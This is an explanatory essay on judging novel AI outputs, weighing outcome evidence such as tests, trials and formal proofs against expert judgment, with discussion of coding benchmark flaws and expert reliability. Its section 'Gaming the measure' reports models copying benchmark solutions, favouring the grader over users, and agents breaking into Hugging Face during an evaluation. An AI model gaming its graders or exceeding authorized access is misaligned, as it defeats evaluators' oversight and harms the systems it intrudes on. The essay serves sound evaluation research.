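# Outcome evidence versus expert judgment in validating novel AI outputs

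## What counts as an outcome and what counts as a judgment

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of computer code, and within a day the maintainers of the checking software certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). No mathematician yet understood the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

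When an AI system proposes a game move, medical treatment, forecast or policy that specialists doubt or cannot assess, whoever decides whether to accept it can draw on two kinds of evidence. Outcome evidence is the result of testing the output in a way that does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. Expert judgment is a specialist's assessment from inspecting the output without seeing the outcome. For example, a surgeon who reads a treatment plan and thinks it dangerous has made an expert judgment, while the death rate among patients who received the treatment is outcome evidence.

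Ground truth is the fact that would settle whether an output is correct or good. A patient either has cancer or does not, whatever a doctor or test reports, and outcome evidence and expert judgment are both ways of finding out which. People who build AI systems often use the phrase more loosely, to mean the answers in the data set they use to train and score a model. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) describe 11 months observing a health care organization whose managers were piloting five AI tools. One tool sorted mammograms into likely cancer and likely benign, and in its developers' tests it had beaten every radiologist in the comparison. The managers found that the developers had scored it against the opinion of a panel of radiologists who had looked at a single mammogram per case. The profession's standard is a pathology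 result from a biopsy, together with the patient's health over the following years. The tool's score therefore measured agreement with a panel that had less information than a clinic would require, and included no outcome evidence. The managers decided to design a new tool with their own data scientists.

In some fields, developers have better evidence than expert judgment. For example, they can use insurance claims and government payouts to label a tropical storm as highly damaging. But Lebovitz and colleagues found no single method that specialists accept as the standard for determining the boundary of a brain tumor. In hiring, AI vendors commonly count anyone who passed all the interviews as a good candidate, while an employer presumably cares more about how the person performs in the years afterwards.

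### Four kinds of outcome evidence

Game results are the easiest outcomes to collect in large numbers. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win that game. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the new proof may be mathematics' equivalent of that move. But a win depends on the whole game, and an opponent's later mistake can decide it. Although a long match is good evidence that one player is stronger than another, a single win is much weaker evidence that a particular move was good.

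In an experiment, researchers apply the AI system's recommendation in the world and measure what follows. The strongest form is the randomized trial, in which researchers choose at random who receives an intervention, so they can attribute later differences to the intervention. Trials need many participants because people vary a great deal, and the outcome that matters may take years to appear. To save time, researchers often measure a proxy outcome instead, which is available earlier or costs less. Cancer researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, and a common example is tumor shrinkage in place of survival.

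A formal proof counts as an outcome because the result of checking it does not depend on opinion, even though the check involves no event in the outside world. The author writes the proof as code for a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the benefit to mathematicians as less need for repeated manual checking. A small core of the software, the kernel, determines whether the proof is valid, and repeating the check gives the same result. Yates notes that checking a major proof usually takes the mathematical community months; here it took a day. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. People still have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis."

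Realized forecasts are predictions whose date has come. They are easy to check, but a single one carries little information about the forecaster's skill. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. One was solved on November 20. This doesn't show that the forecast was poor, because events to which a perfect forecaster gives a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. Telling a poor forecaster from an unlucky one requires scoring a long run of forecasts together.

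| Kind of outcome | Speed | Noise | Cost | Match between test and claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game result | Minutes to days | Moderate for one game, low over many | Low, especially between programs | Exact for winning against these opponents; loose for a single move or for anything outside the game |
| Experiment | Weeks to years | High in small samples | High | Close if researchers measure the outcome that matters; looser with a proxy |
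| Formal proof | Hours to days once the code exists | None from chance, though software can have bugs | Low to check, traditionally high to write | Exact for the formal statement |
| Realized forecast | Set by the date of the event | High for one forecast, low over many | Low | Exact for the question as worded; loose for the reasoning behind it |

When a claim is about the world, faster tests tend to match it less closely. Games and formal mathematics have fast, clean tests because people fixed the rules or axioms beforehand. For a treatment or an economic policy, a test that finishes within a week usually tests something other than the claim.

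### Errors, and how much a result is worth

Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is a false rejection. Formal proof, the cleanest of the four kinds, produced a false acceptance in July 2026. A researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel passed it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. If AlphaGo's makers had let the commentators veto its 37th move, a veto would have been a false rejection. False rejections are harder to notice because people rarely test what they have already turned down, so an institution that rejects too much can go for years without learning of it.

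How often a test leads to false rejection depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose an AI system proposes a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%. Researchers give it to 50 patients and the old treatment to another 50. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, this trial has a power of about 17%, so about five times in six the researchers will see no convincing benefit and may discard a treatment that works. With 400 patients in each group, the power rises to about 81%.

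The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of seeing it if the output is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the output is wrong. A ratio above 1 favors the output, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. In the example, suppose "right" means that the treatment adds ten percentage points and "wrong" means that it adds nothing. A useless treatment will still show a significant benefit about 2.5% of the time, by luck. A significant benefit in the large trial therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 81 to 2.5, or 32, which is strong support for the treatment. Failure to find a benefit in the small trial has a ratio of 83 to 97.5, or about 0.85, which is very weak evidence against it. The same failure in the large trial has a ratio of about 0.19, or roughly five to one against the treatment. How much a failure to find a benefit counts against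 a treatment thus depends on the number of patients in the trial.

Expert opinions have likelihood ratios too. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90% of wrong proposals and 60% of right ones. An objection from this reviewer has a ratio of 60 to 90, about 0.67, regardless of the reviewer's seniority or how firmly they object. Approval is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 4, because the reviewer passes 40% of right proposals and 10% of wrong ones.

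### Each kind of evidence contains some of the other

In practice, outcome evidence and expert judgment are rarely separate, because specialists choose the test, define success and interpret the result. For the Riemann proof, experts in Lean and in number theory vetted the formal statement before a computer checked the proof against it. In a drug trial, doctors choose the outcome to measure, decide how large a gain would matter and judge which deaths the drug caused. Someone has to word a forecasting question and later declare it resolved. A biopsy result is also a pathologist's interpretation of a tissue sample.

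Some validation rests almost entirely on expert judgment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes automated judges that grade AI systems' answers about the news. The team interviewed senior specialists, turned their reasoning into written standards, had other experts label answers by those standards, and tuned an AI judge to reproduce the labels. Where experts disagreed, a senior colleague decided, and in the hardest cases a larger group took a majority vote. On political and editorial neutrality, the judge scored 0.86 against the expert consensus, where 1 would be a perfect match. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.72 on a different scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures are good evidence that the judge can stand in for the panel, but not that the panel is right. The lead authors work at Forum AI, which builds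 such evaluations, and have an interest in the method's reputation. Still, it is not obvious what outcome could settle whether a news summary is neutral, so a disciplined panel may be the best standard available.

Expert judgment also depends on outcomes, since specialists acquire their skill from past ones. Goldfarb and colleagues base their case for experts partly on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice in it with feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters are standard examples. Long-range political prediction doesn't meet these conditions, and experts have done badly at it.

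Feedback can also mislead when there seems to be plenty of it. Lebovitz and colleagues give the case of a patient who never returns to the clinic. The doctor may conclude that the diagnosis was accurate and the treatment worked, when the patient actually got worse and went elsewhere. A career of such cases produces confidence without much accuracy. An expert's opinion is partly a summary of earlier outcomes, and it deserves about as much weight as the record it summarizes.

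### Why novel outputs strain expert judgment

Novel AI outputs are particularly difficult for experts to judge because they lie outside the cases from which the experts learned. A clinician who has seen a thousand cases of pneumonia can often judge a proposed treatment for the next one at a glance. That quick judgment is less reliable when the treatment combines drugs that nobody has combined before.

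De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the proofs mathematicians write for each other are full of gaps and tacit assumptions, and that readers rely on the community's shared background to follow them. A referee who knows the area can fill the gaps. If the central ideas are new, the referee lacks the background to do this and has to work through the argument line by line or give up.

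The amount of material makes this worse. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version of Alpöge's proof is 60,000 pages long. Williams recounts that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026.

Past cases also shape what experts think is possible, and therefore which claims they think are worth considering. Williams notes that Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A referee who expected the same would have had reason to think an AI proof in 2026 was probably wrong before reading it.

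An expert who finds a specific flaw in an output gives evidence against it, possibly decisive evidence. But one who simply cannot follow the output gives almost none, because experts would also fail to follow a correct argument if it were unfamiliar enough. These two responses are easy to confuse when both are reported as "the experts are not convinced".

The strain also arises with human proofs, and it can be temporary. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his work with colleagues months before, and mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had come to understand an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis,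 so expert judgment was available in that case, though only after the proof appeared.

### What depends on the verdict

People use a verdict on an AI output for three purposes, and the consequences of an error differ for each. The simplest purpose is accepting a single result. Yates observes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A wrongly accepted result on the hypothesis would therefore have spread quickly through number theory. Mathematicians can withdraw a theorem, but a surgeon who acts on a wrong treatment recommendation may be unable to reverse the harm.

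Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system must judge outputs it has not yet produced. One brilliant answer is weak evidence of the quality of the next ten thousand, so the buyer needs to know how often the system fails, how badly, and on which kinds of case. Lebovitz and colleagues followed pilots of five tools at a hospital. All five came with impressive performance figures, but several did extremely poorly when the hospital's managers tried them out.

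The third use is rewarding a model in training. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that outputs which earned approval become more likely. If graders regularly accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to produce more answers of that kind, so an error rate that would be tolerable in journal refereeing can become a systematic fault. False rejections also do damage, because they train the model away from correct but unfamiliar ideas. Developers like game wins and checked proofs as rewards partly because flattery and polish do not affect them, though a model can still learn to exploit a bug in the checker.

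For tasks without such a test, researchers are developing scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks the people cannot fully judge themselves. One approach breaks a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Another has a second AI system look for flaws for a person to confirm, on the theory that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. The scrutiny of Masullo's draft is a small example. According to the news agency IANS (2026), mathematicians used several AI models to identify problems in the draft, and Vakil said that these needed resolving before anyone could accept the proof. A third approach, the consistency check, tests whether a system's answers to related questions fit together, and it needs no ground truth. Researchers can measure how well such methods work on questions whose answers they know and the overseers do not. It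 is much harder to establish whether good results there carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

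## Checking that the outcome measures what is claimed

Anyone weighing a test result against an expert's opinion should first write the claim in one sentence, then work out what a passed test would and would not show about it. Suppose an AI system has repaired a program that used to crash. One run can show whether the program still crashes on a particular file. It can't establish that the bug is gone, because that claim covers every file that could trigger it. The claim that the project should adopt the repair also depends on whether the new code breaks anything else and whether other programmers can maintain it. A specialist who rejects the repair for either of those reasons is not contradicting the test result.

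Passing a test commonly fails to establish the claim in one of three ways. The test may cover only part of the claim, as a proxy outcome does in medicine. It may be faulty, passing wrong outputs or failing right ones. Or the result may be due more to selection or gaming than to the quality of the output. Software has some of the best-documented examples, because developers run the same tests on many AI-written changes and specialists can examine those changes later.

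### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair, and proposes a change. Automated tests then check the change. Some of these tests failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The change counts as correct only if it passes all of them. AI companies used the score for years as a standard measure of coding ability.

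Real projects apply a different standard. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads each proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and either merges it or asks for revisions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the two standards. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

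Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, or 35 points without the adjustment. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

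The maintainers gave several reasons for refusing. Some of the code was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. Some changes solved the problem but broke other parts of the program. Others did not solve the problem, even though they had passed every test.

The experts were right to overrule the tests here, but the reason depends on the type of fault. When a maintainer finds that a change doesn't solve the problem, anyone can confirm it by running the code, so the objection is in effect a better test than the original. Poor style matters when deciding whether to merge the change, partly because future maintainers will have to work with the code. But if the claim is only that the reported bug is gone, poor style doesn't count against it, and the passed test is still valid evidence.

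METR does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The reviewers also worked on old problems without their usual automated checks. But METR told the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the exact share is out of date.

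*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built around the maintainers' standard. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set the criteria a change would have to meet before they merged it. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. A solution that fails one of these scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the remaining marks. Ordinary tests check what the code does. Another check runs the AI system's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they ought to fail. A language model grades readability and design against written instructions.

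One of the tasks was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if a programmer later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of each long warning would go to the new destination. Under the task's criteria, this fault was blocking.

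Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a system that fixes a bug in one place should notice the same bug in parallel code, even if the instructions mention only the first. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives newer figures from Anthropic of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These are average scores, not merge rates. A solution can clear every blocking criterion and still lose marks, so the share of solutions that clear them all is at least as high as the score.

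The stricter criteria also widened the gap between the models' scores. Across the eight models Cognition compared, the best and worst scores were about 11 points apart on version 1.1 and about 28 points apart on version 2.0. A buyer who had seen only the earlier scores could easily have concluded that the weaker models were nearly as good as the best.

No maintainer reads the individual solutions in FrontierCode. The benchmark applies expert judgment that its authors wrote down beforehand, so its scores depend on the quality of those criteria. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in the benchmark catalog of the research organization Epoch AI, carries the label "Not enough info".

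### Right answers and wrong arguments

Tests in mathematics often check only the final answer, because a computer can compare two numbers much more easily than it can judge an argument. Such a test can miss gaps in the reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number C for which a² + b² ≥ C·ab holds for all positive a and b. A solver who tries a = b = 1 gets 2 ≥ C and answers 2. That is correct, but the solver has shown only that C cannot be larger than 2. To show that 2 always works, the solver would also need to show that a² + b² − 2ab is never negative, which is true because it equals (a − b)².

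The same shortcut fails on a slightly different problem. For a² + 4b² ≥ C·ab, trying a = b = 1 suggests that C is 5. The true answer is 4, because the tightest case is a = 2b. A method that doesn't work would get full marks on a test that happened to include only problems of the first type.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured the gap between right answers and sound reasoning on olympiad-level inequalities. They rewrote each problem so that it had a short answer, such as the best constant for which the inequality holds. One automated judge marked the answer, and four others checked the reasoning for common faults, including a general conclusion drawn from a special case and a missing logical step. Of the 29 models tested, even leading ones such as OpenAI's o1 produced a right answer with sound reasoning less than 10% of the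 time. Scores fell by up to 65.5 percentage points when the reasoning counted as well as the answer.

The judges were also AI systems, and the models were from 2025. Current models are far stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. But FrontierMath, too, grades final answers, so the score doesn't measure how many of the arguments behind them were sound.

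How much this matters depends on the claim. An engineer who needs the value of C and can confirm it independently loses little if the argument was poor. Someone who wants a proof, or wants to know whether the method will work on the next problem, also needs a sound argument. A proof assistant can check the argument, although the formal definitions can still contain a shortcut.

### Tests that reject correct work

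A faulty test can also fail a correct output. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

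They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid repairs failed because they used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often repaired the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

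The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that were difficult for its model. But the audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved 95% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 79%. The best reported scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and the flawed tests may have caused some of that slowdown.

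METR's reviewers also looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected repair on only one of 27 problems. This conflicts with OpenAI's result less than it seems to, because OpenAI selected its sample for difficulty and METR did not select its small sample that way. A test can be accurate for most outputs and still be unreliable for the hard cases, which are often where people most want to know whether an AI system has done something new.

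OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review led by AI agents put the figure at 27.4%, while human engineers put it at 34.1%. Some tests checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

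The post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* includes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous instructions or overly narrow tests. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it excludes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts come to between 23% and 25%, so the audits roughly agree.

An expert who wants to overrule a failed test should therefore point to the requirement the output failed and explain why it isn't part of the claim. "The test demands a function name the task never gave" is a good reason, and another engineer can check it. A general feeling that the repair looks fine is a much weaker reason.

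### Counting the attempts

Even a sound test can mislead if people hear only about the successes. Suppose an AI system proposes 20 worthless trading rules, and each goes through a test that a worthless rule passes 5% of the time. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. With 100 worthless rules, it is over 99%. AI systems can easily produce many candidates, so one impressive result may come with a great many unreported failures.

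Testing many rules and reporting only that at least one passed greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a rule that works passes the test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time. If someone tests a single rule and it passes, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 5, or 16, which is good evidence that the rule works. Now suppose someone tests 20 rules. If none of them works, at least one will still pass 64% of the time. If exactly one works, at least one will pass 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.4. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 tests will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

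For this reason, anyone who reports a success should also report the number of attempts, so that readers can correct for selection. One way to correct for it is to make the test stricter. If a worthless rule has only a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is back to about 5%, though the stricter test will also miss more rules that work. Another way is to take one winner and test it again on new data. Twenty worthless rules have a 64% chance of producing a winner, and that winner has a 5% chance of passing the second test, so the chance of both is about 3%. The same reasoning applies to a chess program's best result from ten openings.

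People can also make many attempts with a single idea by trying different ways of measuring success. Such choices affected the results when METR examined whether the gap between test scores and merge rates was growing. In its main analysis, merge rates improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily have been zero. For one of the three projects, the trend ran the other way. METR published all of these figures and called the trend weak evidence, but a less careful team could have reported only the version it preferred. Writing down the measure, the sample and the passing mark before the results arrive prevents this.

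Coding scores also involve some selection. Cognition shows each model at the reasoning setting where it scored best. Lu and colleagues disclose this choice and average five runs at each setting before making it, which limits the role of luck. The selection still affects what a score means for a user. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2's 49.1% came from its second-highest setting, Xhigh, while Gemini 4 Carbon ran at Medium. At its maximum setting, Fable scored lower and cost an average of $44.70 per task.

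Companies select results more freely for product launches. The Claude models led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison, but Anthropic chose the tests, and several lines had no score for Carbon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists achievements from testing before release, including three working electronic devices designed from scratch and two solved problems in the physics of black holes. These results show that the models can do such things, but not how often, since the three devices could have come from four attempts or from four hundred.

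### Gaming the measure

An AI system can sometimes pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure, most simply by having already seen the answers. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified draws on public code, which also ends up in the text that developers use to train models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce specific details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem and the exact fix.

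Passing a task can be better evidence of memory than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them depended on a setting that the instructions did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A capable programmer who had never seen the answer would almost certainly fail such a task.

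Other systems find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Training can encourage a more general tendency to aim at the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. This evidence comes from a single training run, and safety training might change the result.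 But it suggests caution when developers use the same measure to train and judge a system, since the system may have learned to satisfy the grader rather than the user.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked. OpenAI has since built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement on this test is large, but OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself, and other tasks may give models different reasons to go beyond their authorized targets.

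### Safeguards

The basic protection is to keep the tests hidden from the system during both training and evaluation. SWE-bench Verified hid the tests from models while they worked, but the repairs were on the public internet and could end up in training data. Lu and colleagues keep the FrontierCode tasks private for this reason. However, outsiders cannot inspect private tasks. The separate audit of SWE-Bench Pro was possible only because anyone could download the public tasks. A reasonable compromise is to let independent auditors examine private tests under an agreement not to release them.

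The system should also have no way to manipulate its score. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it grades each repair with the project's original tests, so a model gains nothing by editing its own copy. It also cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human solution. These precautions address known methods of cheating, and test designers can look for new ones before they use a test. For FrontierCode, each task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, to check that the grading accepts it.

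Finally, a different team should repeat the test, preferably on new cases. New cases expose winners that were only lucky, and a team with nothing to gain from the result has less reason to leave out failures. Running the same test again has a narrower use, which is to check whether the result depends on one team's setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, checked its own setup by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the published figures did not depend on OpenAI's particular equipment. It could not reveal that about 30% of the tasks were broken, because both teams used the same tasks, and engineers had to read the tests to find that out.

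## Finding out how reliable the experts are

How much weight an expert's verdict deserves depends on how often that expert accepts wrong outputs and rejects right ones. An organization can estimate both rates by testing its reviewers on outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. Before testing them, it should ask whether they have had a fair chance to become good at this kind of judgment.

### How experts acquire good judgment

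In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set two conditions: a regular environment and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Both follow from their view of intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory that supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which were new to the medical literature.

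An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about later candidates.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different fields, some physics and similar subjects and others clinical psychology. In his review of the evidence, chess masters, mathematicians, test pilots and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and bad at others. The task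 is therefore a more useful guide to an expert's reliability than the profession.

A chess professional meets both conditions almost perfectly, since the rules never change and every game ends in a result. But a program can still propose a move outside the patterns strong players have learned, as AlphaGo did in Go.

Doctors meet the conditions for some tasks but not others. A doctor who gives a drug for low blood pressure can see within the hour whether it worked, but may never learn which of two cancer drugs would have kept a patient alive longer. A doctor's own actions can also make a prediction come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them.

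Journal referees get fairly good feedback on the errors they report, because authors either concede the point or explain why it is wrong. They get much less feedback on papers they reject for being unconvincing. Refereeing is therefore probably better at teaching people to spot errors than to recognize correct work in an unfamiliar style.

A policy analyst who predicts the long-term effects of a reform is in the worst position, because the outcome takes years to appear and has many causes besides the reform. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The same analyst may still be very good at spotting loopholes in a bill's wording.

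### Experts against formulas

Psychologists and sociologists have been scoring expert predictions against outcomes for about a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early comparison by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied 1,000 men considered for parole in Illinois. Burgess gave each man a point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job. His formula was correct for 86% of the men it predicted would keep to their parole and 51% of those it predicted would violate it. One prison psychiatrist scored 85% and 30%, and another scored 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists also marked some men as uncertain, while the formula made a prediction for everyone.

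In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind. The formulas were more accurate in almost every one, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By one count, the formula did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. In a 2006 analysis of 48 predictions, 52% favored statistical methods and 10% favored the experts.

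One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their personality test profiles. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician, which estimated how much weight the clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights to every case.

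The best-known objection is that experts notice rare, decisive facts. Meehl himself gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. A formula will predict that he goes this Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays home. Meehl accepted that clinicians may be good at noticing such facts, but he replied that we can check how often these guesses are right, too. When an expert overrides the formula on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. Suppose an expert claims to see a "broken leg" in 40 cases and is right in 12. The formula would have been right in the other 28, so the overrides caused 16 more errors than they prevented. An expert who is right in 30 of the 40 should keep the power to override.

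In the studies where formulas beat clinicians, the formulas chose among a few possible outcomes, using data from many similar past cases. Recht argues that under such conditions, with success measured as an average, a statistical rule wins almost by definition. A novel output has few similar past cases, and Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, so these studies don't show that a doctor should defer to an AI system's novel treatment plan. They do support scoring experts on a run of cases, including the ones where they claim special insight.

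### How far experts agree

When outcomes are unavailable, researchers often measure whether experts agree with one another. A common measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things scored:

ICC = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + variance from disagreement)

An ICC of 1 means that the reviewers gave identical scores to each output, and an ICC near 0 means that the scores provide almost no information about which outputs are better. In the usual version, a reviewer who is consistently harsher than the others counts as disagreeing with them. If one reviewer gives four outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ICC is only 0.77, even though both rank the outputs identically.

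In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists had detailed written scales and practiced using them together in a 90-minute session. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning ADHD.

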